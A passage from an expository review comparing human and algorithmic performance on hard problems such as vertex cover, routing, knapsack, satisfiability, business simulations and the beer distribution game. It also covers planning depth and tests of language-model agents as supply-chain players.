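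In *Human Performance on Hard Non-Euclidean Graph Problems*, Carruthers, Masson and Stege (2012) gave such graphs to 14 students, whose selections were roughly 4% to 10% larger than necessary, depending on the kind of graph. This seems at first to contradict the visual account, since people seem to do as well without distances as with them.

But a gap of 10% means something different in the two problems. On one of the graphs the smallest cover has 12 points, so a single unnecessary point makes a gap of 8%. Very bad covers also have smaller gaps than very bad tours. In a graph of 13 points whose smallest cover has 6, selecting every point gives a cover 117% larger than the smallest, whereas a tour that visits 50 random points in random order is typically more than 300% longer than the shortest.

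The students could also make progress with simple rules that need no distances. If a point is the only neighbour of a dead end, selecting it is never a mistake. Repeatedly selecting the point with the most uncovered links can fail, and on the graph with the 12-point cover it leads to a selection of 13. Carruthers and colleagues expected crossing links to make a graph harder by obscuring which points they joined, but found no effect. With 14 participants, they could easily have missed a modest one.

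The wording of the goal may matter as much as the drawing. A person asked for a cover of at most 12 points can check the size of an answer by counting, but to know that a cover of 12 is the smallest, they would have to rule out every cover of 11, which is far beyond working memory. In *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems*, Carruthers, Stege and Masson (2018) compared different ways of stating the goal and concluded that performance depends partly on whether people can represent the goal mentally. They suggest that earlier experiments, which always asked for the best solution, may have underestimated people.

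That seems plausible, but the target number is also extra information. With it, people who have found a cover of 13 know whether to keep looking, and somebody usually has to run an exact solver to choose a useful target. For a fair comparison, the rival program should get the same number.

### A video game with its objects hidden

Drawings can convey much more than distances. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, avoiding spikes and enemies. Players received no instructions about the goal. The experimenters then redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure or the shortest route to the door. They recruited a separate group of 120 people for each version.

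| What the players saw | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured empty space, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
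| Plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is for helps players, but knowing which things are objects helps more. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, whereas only 42 of 120 players did when the objects were drawn as plain blocks. Plain blocks still stand out from the background, so players can go from one to the next and see what happens. When dummy blocks are added, players can't tell which blocks are objects. Even turning the screen by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

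The 20-minute figure for the last version may be an underestimate. Many players gave up, and the experimenters had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Dubey and colleagues tested a learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. The agent started with no knowledge of the world and learned by trial and error, with an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. It needed about 4 million inputs to finish the small game, whether or not the objects were recognisable. People needed about 3,000 inputs with the normal drawings and 6,500 without them. The agent took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its neural network, which is designed to treat similar patches of an image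 similarly.

The agent's figures are now out of date. Some later agents learn many Atari games to about human level from roughly two hours of play. Others are built on models trained on human text and images, so they start with some knowledge of keys, doors and ladders. Hiding what the objects are could slow these agents down too.

Familiar drawings cannot account for the whole human advantage in that experiment. At the small game's rate of about 3,000 inputs a minute, 20 minutes of play is around 60,000 inputs. That is still far fewer than 4 million, even though the game was larger. The players did still know some useful things, such as that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left.

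The same knowledge can also mislead. In another small game a robot could walk straight to a princess, but the empty space contained hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went directly to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Is finding a good picture part of the skill?

One could object that choosing a good representation is part of solving a problem, whereas these experiments treat it as outside help. A planner who turns a list of addresses into a map does useful work that a route-finding program does not do for itself. On this view, it is unfair to take away the map and then blame people for doing badly.

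When a problem is too large for people, they describe it to themselves in simpler terms. Fleischer, Hélie and Pizlo's *The Role of Problem Representation in Producing Near-Optimal TSP Tours* cites an earlier study of the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 frame to put them in order. Players concentrated on one or two tiles at a time and treated the other misplaced tiles as interchangeable. They finished quickly but used many more moves than necessary. The simpler description made the puzzle manageable but left out information they needed to find a short solution.

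Fleischer and colleagues also propose that people unknowingly change the representation of a flat map. The first visual area of the brain receives a distorted copy of the image on the retina, in which one axis is roughly the direction from the centre of gaze and the other is the logarithm of the distance from it. Points on a circle around the centre of gaze lie on a straight line in this copy, so a solver can connect them by following the line.

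To test the idea, Fleischer and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour rule on 1,000 random maps at each of four sizes, from 6 to 50 cities. The rule did at least as well on the distorted maps as on the originals. When the program tried 81 centres of gaze and kept the shortest tour, it did about as well as people. But that version had 81 times as many maps to work on, so the extra search may explain much of the improvement. A preliminary experiment with cities on two concentric circles gives more specific evidence. Some people consistently went around one circle and then the other, while others zigzagged between them. The algorithms tested could produce both kinds of tour on the distorted map, but never the two-circle tour on the original.

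If they are right, this change of representation is a fixed feature of vision, not something a person chooses to suit the problem. In the colour experiment, the participants who made only two switches came closer to choosing deliberately, because they had in effect replaced one confusing map with two ordinary ones.

Baradaran and colleagues modelled this by changing how the pyramid model represented the distances between cities. One version grouped cities by their positions on the screen and considered switching costs only when inserting them into the tour. It did worse than most people and switched too often. Another version first placed the cities in three-dimensional space so that the distances between them matched the costs as closely as possible. The third dimension allows the red cities to be farther from the blue ones, so that cities close together again have a low cost to link. This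 version behaved like the people who made few switches and, after some adjustment of its settings, also reproduced the tours of the more analytical participants. That adjustment weakens the evidence, since a model with enough adjustable settings can reproduce many strategies.

People can therefore adapt a picture they already have, although the wide range of gaps shows that many do not adapt it well. Finding a picture when none is given is a harder test, and the tour experiments above did not include it because the experimenter had already drawn the map. An experimenter could give some people a table of costs, a pencil and plenty of paper, and compare their tours with those of people given the finished map. Some of the people given the table might recover much of what the map provides, at least when the costs come from points on a flat surface. *On Evaluating Human Problem Solving* (Carruthers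 and Stege, 2013) lists both the presentation of a problem and the aids people may use among the choices that can distort studies of human problem solving.

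## Are the instances that are hard for computers also hard for people?

Two instances of the same problem can differ greatly in difficulty even if they have the same size and look alike on the screen. Among such instances, people tend to make the most mistakes on those that need the most computation. The time people take is less closely related to the amount of computation needed.

### Value per kilogram

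Much of the evidence comes from the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Each item has a weight and a value, and the solver looks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight does not exceed the knapsack's capacity. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four items and a capacity of 12, taken here as kilograms.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
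|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 kg | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 kg | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 8 kg | 6 | 0.75 |
| D | 4 kg | 9 | 2.25 |

A greedy solver always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. It takes D and then A, which together weigh 6 kg. C no longer fits, so it adds B and ends with a value of 14. But C and D together weigh exactly 12 kg and are worth 15. Taking A was the mistake, because it left too little room for C.

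Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, measured the difficulty of an instance with an algorithm called Sahni-k, which tries every selection of k items as a starting point, fills the remaining space greedily and keeps the best result. The difficulty is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the optimum. It is 0 if the greedy rule finds the optimum on its own, and 1 in the example, because a solver that starts with C will add D. The work grows quickly with k. With 10 items, the algorithm tries 10 starting selections for k = 1, 45 for k = 2 and 120 for k = 3.

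### Twenty people and eight knapsacks

Murawski and Bossaerts gave 20 people eight instances, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total weight and value, so participants did not have to add them up. They found the best selection in 37% of attempts overall, ranging from 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest. Success fell as k rose. An earlier experiment with 124 people and the same eight instances showed the same pattern.

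The main weakness of this evidence is that there were only eight instances, which adding more people does not solve. Instances with more items were also harder, and so were those in which heavier items tended to be more valuable, which makes values per kilogram harder to compare. Murawski and Bossaerts could not separate the effect of this correlation between weight and value from the effect of k.

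The participants' moves suggest that they used something like the greedy rule. They tended to start with items of high value per kilogram and then looked for improvements. On instances with a high k, people who exchanged several items at once did better. But people rarely removed items they had added early, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced their final one. Sahni-k tries every starting selection, so a poor early choice does not affect its result.

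Participants spent an average of 172 seconds on each attempt and kept searching long after the value had stopped improving. More time and more moves were associated with a higher value, but not with a better chance of finding the optimum. The University of Melbourne's *How do humans solve the knapsack problem?* reports that people put more effort into instances that required more computation but solved fewer of them. Participants also didn't always recognise the optimum when they found it. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31% missed it on their second.

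People's selections were worth 97.4% of the optimum on average, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. Their optimality gap was smallest on the instances they solved least often. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people tried harder on these instances. Another possible reason is that some instances have many selections almost as good as the best one, which makes it easy to get close to the optimum but hard to find it.

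### The solvability threshold

Sahni-k measures difficulty for one algorithm. *Carsten Murawski's research overview* (2026) calls this a shortcoming, because researchers usually don't know which algorithms people use, if any. Murawski's group therefore looked for properties of the instances themselves that predict difficulty.

These properties are easiest to explain for a yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether any selection within the capacity is worth at least a given target. In the four-item example, three selections reach a target of 12, one reaches 15 and none reaches 16. A solver with a low target soon finds a selection that meets it. A very high target is easy to rule out. The four items are worth 20 together and each is worth at least 2, so a target of 19 would require all of them, but they are too heavy. Targets close to the best possible value usually take the most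 checking.

Large random instances are nearly always solvable when their constraints are loose and nearly always unsolvable when they are tight. The switch happens within a narrow range called the solvability threshold. Yadav and colleagues ran two solvers on random knapsack instances with up to 50 items, and both took longest near the threshold. With 50 items, the hardest instances had a capacity of 40% to 52% of the total weight and a target of 52% to 68% of the total value. The target can be a larger share than the capacity because a solver can choose items that are valuable for their weight.

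Yadav and colleagues also analysed the moves of 22 people who each tried to find the best selection in 15 instances of 10 items. They treated each pause between moves as time spent deciding whether any selection could beat the current one. The pauses were longest near the threshold. People also paused for a long time at the start, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to reading the items.

This is weak evidence that people find the threshold hard. The current value serves as the target and rises as the knapsack fills, so people approach the threshold late in an attempt. By then they often have to take something out before they can add anything, and they would probably pause anyway.

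### Light bulbs, routes and knapsacks

Setting the target in advance makes for a better test. Murawski's overview describes a later study, led by Pablo Franco and Karlo Doroc, that compared three yes-or-no tasks. In the knapsack task, people had to decide whether any selection reached a target value, and in the route task, whether any route through all the cities was short enough.

The third task was satisfiability, a standard problem in logic, presented as a puzzle with light bulbs. Each bulb has three switches, and any one of them can light it. A few variables control all the switches, so setting a variable one way may light some bulbs but turn off switches for others. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables lights every bulb.

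The experimenters recruited 24 people for the satisfiability task and 23 for the route task, and took the knapsack results from an earlier experiment. Half of the instances in each task were near the threshold, and the rest were well above or below it.

| Task | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer near the threshold | Variation between instances explained by distance from the best value |
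|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 20 cities | 40 s | 85% | 8 times lower | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 s | 83% | 4 times lower | 47% |
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 s | 87% | 5 times lower | 17% |

At these odds, someone who is right 95% of the time away from the threshold would be right near it about 70% of the time on routes, 83% on knapsacks and 80% on bulbs. The last column uses a measure the experimenters call instance complexity, which is the distance between the target and the best achievable value, adjusted for the size of the instance. In the four-item example, a target of 16 differs from the best value by 1 and the total is 20, so the distance is 1/20, or 0.05. A smaller distance means a harder instance. Computing the distance requires solving the instance first.

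People could make most of their mistakes near the threshold without searching for a solution. If they judged the length of the best route by eye, they would be wrong most often when the target was close to that length, just as people struggle to tell which of two nearly equal lines is longer. The strong result for routes could therefore reflect either the difficulty of searching or errors in judging length.

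The satisfiability task gives better evidence that people search for a solution. Its solvable instances all had a distance of zero, yet people were more accurate when more settings lit all the bulbs, as one would expect if they were looking for such a setting.

People's times differ more clearly from those of programs. *Relaxation in graph coloring and satisfiability problems* notes that programs need little effort to show that an instance with far too many constraints is unsolvable, so their times fall again beyond the threshold. Compared with instances near the threshold, people were about 8 seconds faster on routes with generous targets and 39 seconds faster on puzzles with few bulbs. But their times did not fall beyond the threshold. Routes with impossibly short targets took them about as long as routes near the threshold, and puzzles with too many bulbs took about 8 seconds longer than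 puzzles near it. Some of that extra time probably went into reading 35 bulbs instead of 24.

### Eleven ways to predict a hard map

In *Comparison of eleven measures for estimating difficulty of open-loop TSP instances*, Sengupta and Fränti (2021) used two games to study routes that visit every point but need not return to the start. In the first, players with smartphones visited outdoor targets in any order, and Sengupta and Fränti counted their mistakes in 252 games. In the second, people who knew the travelling salesman problem joined dots on a screen until they found the shortest route, and the screen showed how far their current route was from the optimum. Sengupta and Fränti recorded 12,244 solving times from this game. They also timed Concorde, a TSP solver, on the maps.

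One of their own measures counts the branches in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points, which a program can find quickly. A branch is a point with three or more links, and the route has to depart from the tree there. If the tree has no branches, it is a single path and so must be the shortest route.

The table shows the strength of the correlations, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, without their direction.

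| Measure | People's mistakes outdoors | People's time on screen | Concorde's time on the screen maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of points on the convex hull | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Crossings among all possible links | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Branches | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Branches divided by number of points | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| How often the best route passes over nearer points | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

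The first four measures predict difficulty for both people and Concorde, but much of this is an effect of size. The number of crossings correlates at 0.98 with the number of points, and the number of branches predicts time much less well once it is divided by the number of points. Adding any other measure to the number of points raised the correlation with people's time from 0.38 to at most 0.39.

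Structure seems to matter more for mistakes, which still had a correlation of 0.44 with branches per point. But the margin of error for the outdoor results is about 0.24 either way, so the ranking of the measures outdoors is uncertain. None of the measures predicted the outdoor players' optimality gaps well, perhaps because navigating took most of their attention.

The last row of the table shows a difficulty that depends on strategy. Outdoor players often went to the nearest target, so they made more mistakes where the best route skipped nearer targets. The same measure had almost no relation to how long people or Concorde took to find the exact optimum on the screen maps.

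### From handling blocks to search rules

Kardeş and colleagues tried to describe human and algorithmic puzzle solving in the same terms. They started with a program that places Soma Cube pieces in any free space and backs up when it gets stuck. They then added rules based on how people handle real blocks. Under one rule, the program fills the bottom layer first, as people tend to do because of gravity. Under another, it abandons any position with an isolated hole of one or two cells, since every piece has at least three cubes. The program can also store partial assemblies that lead to many solutions. They compare this to chunking, in which experts remember familiar groups of pieces as single units.

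They measured the benefit of each rule by the effective branching factor, the number b for which 1 + b + b² + ... + b⁶ equals the number of positions the search generates. Reducing b from 3 to 2 cuts the search from 1,093 positions to 127. Checking for holes and storing assemblies gave the largest reductions, although finding useful assemblies takes computation beforehand.

Researchers can use this measure to calculate how much a human-like rule would help. But Kardeş and colleagues tested no people and relied on earlier psychological research to connect the rules to human thinking. An experiment could record whether people working with real blocks abandon a position as soon as such a hole appears.

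### Shared difficulty and different methods

The results suggest that intuition does not let people avoid the difficulty created by a problem's structure. This seems true of approximate solutions too. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues' *How well can humans approximate optimality in computationally hard problems?* covers an experiment, described by Murawski, in which people's solutions were worse on problems that are harder in theory to approximate. The knapsack problem is among the easier ones, because polynomial-time methods can guarantee a solution as close to the optimum as desired, so people's average value of 97.4% on it is weak evidence about how they would do on other problems.

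Even if the same instances are hard for people and for a program, the two may use different algorithms. Yadav and colleagues ran two solvers that work in different ways on random knapsacks, and both were slowest on the same kinds of instance. A person could also find those instances hard while using a method different from both.

People also fail for reasons unrelated to how much computation an instance needs. Murawski reports that acute stress made decisions worse at every level of difficulty, and that people aged 65 and over did worse than younger adults, particularly on the easier knapsack instances. A program with less time to run would normally fail on the hardest instances first. The age gap may be smaller on hard instances partly because younger adults also do badly on them, which leaves less room for a difference.

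None of these experiments shows how human difficulty grows with size. A satisfiability puzzle with five variables has only 32 possible settings, which a program can check almost instantly. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* compares satisfiability problems with two and three variables per clause. Both have a threshold where search takes longest. As variables are added, the time at this peak grows polynomially with two variables per clause and exponentially with three. Five variables in total are too few to tell which kind of growth people would face.

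The times for joining dots leave the same question open. Sengupta and Fränti fitted a straight line, 1.4n − 3.2 seconds for n points, and a curve, 0.03n² + 0.19n + 4.9, which seemed to fit better. The line gives 67 seconds and the curve 89 seconds at 50 points, the largest size in the data, but at 200 points they would give about 5 and 21 minutes. They also left out games longer than five minutes, because players sometimes walked away from the screen. This may have removed some slow but genuine solutions, so the true growth could be steeper than in either formula.

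## How well do people manage many interacting variables at once?

Without notes, people can work out the interactions among about four variables, but hardly more. In simulated businesses, where decisions also take time to have an effect, they fall well short of the calculated optimum. But the program that calculates the optimum often uses information the players lack, so poor thinking accounts for only part of the shortfall.

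### Four variables at a time

Working memory holds information while a person is using it. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in it. An item can be a group of smaller units, which psychologists call a chunk. The digits 1, 9, 6 and 9 are four items to someone who sees no pattern in them, but one to someone who reads them as the year of the first moon landing. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described how people remember more by recoding small units into larger ones.

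Relating items makes different demands on people from storing them. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips therefore measured a task's difficulty by the number of variables a person has to relate at once. Halford, Baker and colleagues looked for the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions.

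Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a task with graphs about buying cakes. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones more strongly when the cakes are iced than when they are plain. In a three-way interaction, icing could strengthen that preference more for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. Interpreting such a graph correctly requires considering all the variables together.

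The participants in the 2005 experiment were academics used to this kind of data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). They were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that their confidence also fell.

This limit applies to what people can do in their heads. If each variable has two values, a five-way interaction involves 32 averages. With pencil and paper, a person could subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left, which measures the interaction. That takes 31 subtractions, but the person only has to think about two numbers at a time. General experience with such graphs evidently did not remove the limit, but long practice with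 one particular set of variables might raise it, because people could learn to treat some combinations as chunks.

The experiment also does not establish a limit on how many decision variables a person can handle. People draw good tours through dozens of cities because they can work on one part of the map at a time. They are more likely to struggle when a problem can't be divided this way. The University of Queensland warns that an overloaded worker may then fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves out something important.

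### A shirt company with 15 decisions a month

The Tailorshop is a business simulation that the psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed in the 1980s. The player runs a small shirt company for 12 months and makes 15 decisions a month, about things such as shirt prices, wages, advertising, raw material, machines and workers. The aim is to make the company worth as much as possible at the end. Players see the resulting sales and stocks each month, but not the equations that produce them.

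In *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, Sager, Barth and colleagues (2011) recovered the equations from the original program. Many of the variables interact. For example, the company starts with 10 machines and 8 workers, so another machine adds nothing to production until the player hires more workers.

The best price also depends on production. At the starting level of demand, customers buy at most 829 × e^(−p²/4,250) shirts at a price of p. A company with plenty of shirts takes in the most money at a price of 46, when it sells 503 of them. A company with only 400 shirts should charge about 56, because at 46 customers would want about 100 more shirts than it has.

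Sager and colleagues used data from 174 people who each played once. For every player and every month, they ran a solver from the company's actual state to calculate the best final balance still possible. Any drop in this figure from one month to the next is the amount that month's decisions cost the player. Monthly profit is a worse measure of those decisions, because buying machines or material can lower profit now and raise it later.

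At the start, the highest final balance that players could reach averaged 397,613 money units. By the beginning of the last month, it had fallen 44% to 220,717. It fell by between 13,000 and 19,000 in a typical month, with slightly larger drops early in the year. Most players then failed to make full use of the final month, so they ended with even less. By the formula for the final balance, the company was worth about 251,000 when they took it over, so the average player ran it at a loss.

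The same method can show which decisions lost money. In the final month, one player charged 53 for a shirt when the best price was about 65, which cost an estimated 5,600. The player also wasted 3,700 on advertising, which raises demand only in the following month.

The optimum is less certain here than in the travelling salesman problem. The Tailorshop equations are nonconvex, and the exact solver Couenne solved one player's last month in about 3 seconds but ran out of memory after seven hours on that player's last two months together. Sager and colleagues therefore took their averages from a local solver that restarted from random points and allowed fractions of a worker. A solver restricted to whole workers and machines reached an average of only 340,163 from the start, though it may often have stopped at solutions far from the best.

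The simulation also mistakenly lets each additional van raise demand without limit, so players can make as large a profit as they like by buying enough vans. To get a finite optimum, Sager and colleagues fixed the number of vans at whatever each player had chosen. None of the 174 players had noticed the mistake, but it was discovered in a related study in which people could play several times. Performance on a single attempt may therefore be a poor measure of what people can work out with practice.

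The solver's main advantage was that it had the equations and the price of raw material in every future month. Material cost 5.19 in the seventh month and between 6.77 and 8.02 in the next four, so the optimal plan was to buy most of the rest of the year's supply in the seventh month. Players almost never did this, but they could not have known that the price was about to rise. Even a perfect reasoner with only the players' information would have fallen short of the calculated optimum.

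Feedback based on the optimum helps people. In *A web-based feedback study on optimization-based training and analysis*, Engelhart, Funke and Sager (2017) trained players on a new version of the Tailorshop without the original's mistakes. *Optimization-based Analysis and Training of Human Decision Making* (Engelhart, 2015) reports that in the same study, of 148 people, this feedback could improve performance significantly, and some players did far better than a control group that received none. The benefit depended on how the experimenters presented the feedback.

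Dörner also had people run simulated towns and regions. They tended to deal with one pressing problem at a time and to overlook side effects and delayed consequences. Players of the Tailorshop face many variables and several delays at once, so it is hard to tell whether their difficulty comes from the number of variables or from the delays. A simpler game, with one decision a week, makes it easier to separate these causes.

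### Forgetting what is already on order

In the beer distribution game, which dates from the 1960s, four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives goods, ships what the next player down the chain has ordered and decides how much to order from the next one up, except that the factory decides how much to brew. The team tries to minimise its total cost, which is 0.50 a week for each unit in stock and 1.00 a week for each unit of unfilled orders. Players cannot talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and orders take several weeks to arrive.

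Sterman (1989) found in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* that players do not take full account of the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. A simplified example shows why this is expensive. A retailer has long sold 4 units a week, wants to keep 12 in stock and receives each order four weeks after placing it. Demand then rises to 8 a week and stays there. For the first four weeks, only the old orders of 4 arrive, so the stock falls by 4 a week whatever the retailer does.

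A retailer who ignores the supply line (goods ordered but not yet delivered) orders 8 units each week to meet demand, plus however many units the stock is short of 12. A retailer who counts the supply line needs 44 units in total, made up of 12 in stock and four deliveries of 8. After the first week this retailer has 8 in stock and 12 on the way, so the right order is the remaining 24.

| Week | Stock if the retailer ignores the supply line | Order | Stock if the retailer counts it | Order |
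|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The first retailer orders the same missing units again every week until they arrive, and ends up with 52 in stock. Over the ten weeks this costs 92, compared with 46 for the second retailer. The wholesaler faces a harder problem, because the orders it receives climb to 24 and then drop to zero while customers steadily buy 8 a week. If the wholesaler overreacts in the same way, the swings grow further up the supply chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Some amplification is reasonable when deliveries are slow, as even the second retailer's first order is three times the weekly demand.

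Sterman fitted a rule to the players' decisions. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, give the average estimates, which put a player's order at

forecast demand + 0.26 × (17 − stock − 0.34 × supply line),

or zero if this is negative. So players counted only about a third of the supply line.

Accounts of Sterman's experiment commonly put the average team's cost at about ten times the benchmark, but that ratio depends heavily on the pattern of demand. In Sterman's game, customer demand rose once and then stayed constant, so a good ordering rule cost very little. Joo and colleagues simulated a chain in which daily demand varied randomly between 0 and 8. The rule fitted to Sterman's players cost 1,284, compared with 593 for an order-up-to rule, which each day orders enough to bring stock plus supply line, minus unfilled orders, back to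 a fixed target. The fitted rule cost only 2.2 times as much, partly because random demand is expensive for any rule.

The working-memory limit cannot fully explain this mistake. To apply the order-up-to rule, a player only has to add and subtract the target, the stock, the unfilled orders and the supply line, which can be done on paper. The players seem to have left out the supply line even though they could have handled it. Goods on order are easy to overlook because they don't relieve today's shortage.

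### Language models in the same game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as players, with a separate copy of a model running each of the four companies. It compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Earlier models incurred about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. With a spending limit and extra information about demand, the best system's costs were 80% lower.

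Costs varied widely between games. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 over 30 games with identical settings, but its worst game cost 8,644. The reported saving implies that the students averaged about 5,900, so a company using this model could sometimes do worse than a typical student team. Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers for each order did not make the results more stable. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and that repeated sampling reproduced the same faulty reasoning.

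Beating students is also a low standard if a simple formula does better than both the students and the method that beat them. Joo and colleagues included such a formula in their comparison, although they used Sterman's fitted rule to represent human performance instead of testing a group of people.

| Who places the orders | Average cost | Compared with the order-up-to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | – |
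| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 4% more |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 16% more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 44% more |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 77% more |
| Rule fitted to Sterman's players | 1,284 | 116% more |

All four models did better than the human-like rule and worse than the formula. They ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more. The experiment also used only ten sequences of demand. In another test, Joo and colleagues warned the agents that a typhoon might close the port that supplied the importer. The warning raised the average cost of all four chains, though the increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models. In most of the chains, even the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. This drew extra goods down the chain before the port closed, away from the importer that would need them.

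*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) reports a pilot in which three small models ran a similar supply chain, except that an unfilled order was a lost sale. Their orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand at the retailer, and 13 to 179 times as much at the far end of the chain. The models often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game gave them no reason to order in batches. When Amar replayed games with the same model and customer demand, the size of the swings sometimes changed 17-fold. Because results vary this much, comparing the models with student teams, who are due to play by the same rules, will take many more games than the pilot's three per condition.

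### Unfamiliar rules and no spreadsheet

One could object that these tasks give people unfamiliar rules, little practice and no tools, and then compare them with a program that has the equations. This objection is largely right for the Tailorshop, because managers would normally know, or could find out, that advertising takes a month to work, and they would put the figures in a spreadsheet. A fairer comparison would give the players the equations and a computer, or make the program discover the rules from a few simulated months of play, as in experiments on unknown functions.

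The objection is weaker in the beer game, because the order-up-to rule uses only information that players have or can easily record. The rule does need a target, and Joo and colleagues found the best one, 20 units for every company except the factory, by testing many values on 400 simulated sequences of demand. But a player could calculate a similar target by hand. Expected demand over the four days until an order arrives is 16 units, and the researchers' formula for the safety margin adds 2, which gives 18.

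Better information also helps less than one might expect. In their 2006 experiments, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players in advance how customer demand would vary, and the bullwhip effect still occurred. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) notes that letting players see one another's stocks reduced the effect but did not remove it. A player who knows the demand pattern and everyone's stocks still has to guess how the others will order, and ordering extra can be sensible if the others are likely to panic.

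Business experience does not seem to make much difference either. Long and colleagues cite several studies in which experienced managers and students got similar results in the beer game. But the managers in such studies worked without their usual software, which can track goods on order automatically. Their results may reflect what people do unaided more than how well companies manage their stocks. An experiment could test this by showing some players a running total of stock plus goods on order, next to a target, and keeping everything else the same. If their costs fell close to those of the formula, most of the human disadvantage in this game would come from difficulty keeping track of stock and orders.

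## How far ahead do people search when they plan?

Estimates of how far ahead people look range from one move, for someone new to a board game, to about 14 for chess grandmasters. These estimates come from different games and different methods, so they can't be compared directly. In all of these games, people examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, and much of their skill lies in choosing which ones to examine.

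### 729 million lines of play

A decision tree represents a planning problem. Its root is the current position, and each branch is a possible move to a new position, which has branches of its own. Planning depth is the number of moves a solver looks ahead. With b choices at every position and a depth of d, there are b^d sequences of d moves, which chess players call lines.

A typical chess position offers about 30 moves, as Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) note in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Looking six moves ahead, three by each player, therefore means considering 30^6 = 729 million sequences. Someone who examined one sequence a second without stopping would need about 23 years.

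There are two main ways to reduce the work of searching. The first is to stop before the end of the game and estimate how good the position is. In chess, a crude estimate adds up points for the pieces, with a queen worth more than a pawn. The second is pruning, which means dropping a branch without examining everything beyond it.

Some pruning carries no risk of missing the best move. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees a score of at least 3 and is now considering a second move. If the opponent has a reply that limits the player to 1, the player can reject the second move without looking at any other reply. Programmers call this alpha–beta pruning. A program that examined the best moves first would need only 53,999 of the 729 million lines to find the same best move. Real programs can't order the moves perfectly in advance, so they examine more lines, but a good estimate of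 each position helps them get close.

### Stopping at a large loss

People also prune in ways that can discard the best sequence of moves. Huys and colleagues asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every step won or lost a fixed number of points. Participants had between two and eight steps and tried to finish with the highest total. Eight steps allow 256 sequences.

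The largest gain was 140 points. The largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group, and players sometimes had to take it to reach the largest gain. When the loss was 70, a player who took it to collect 140 gained 70 points overall, so a player who dropped every branch containing the loss gave up many points. When the loss was 140, dropping those branches did not lower the best possible score, because an equally good sequence always avoided them.

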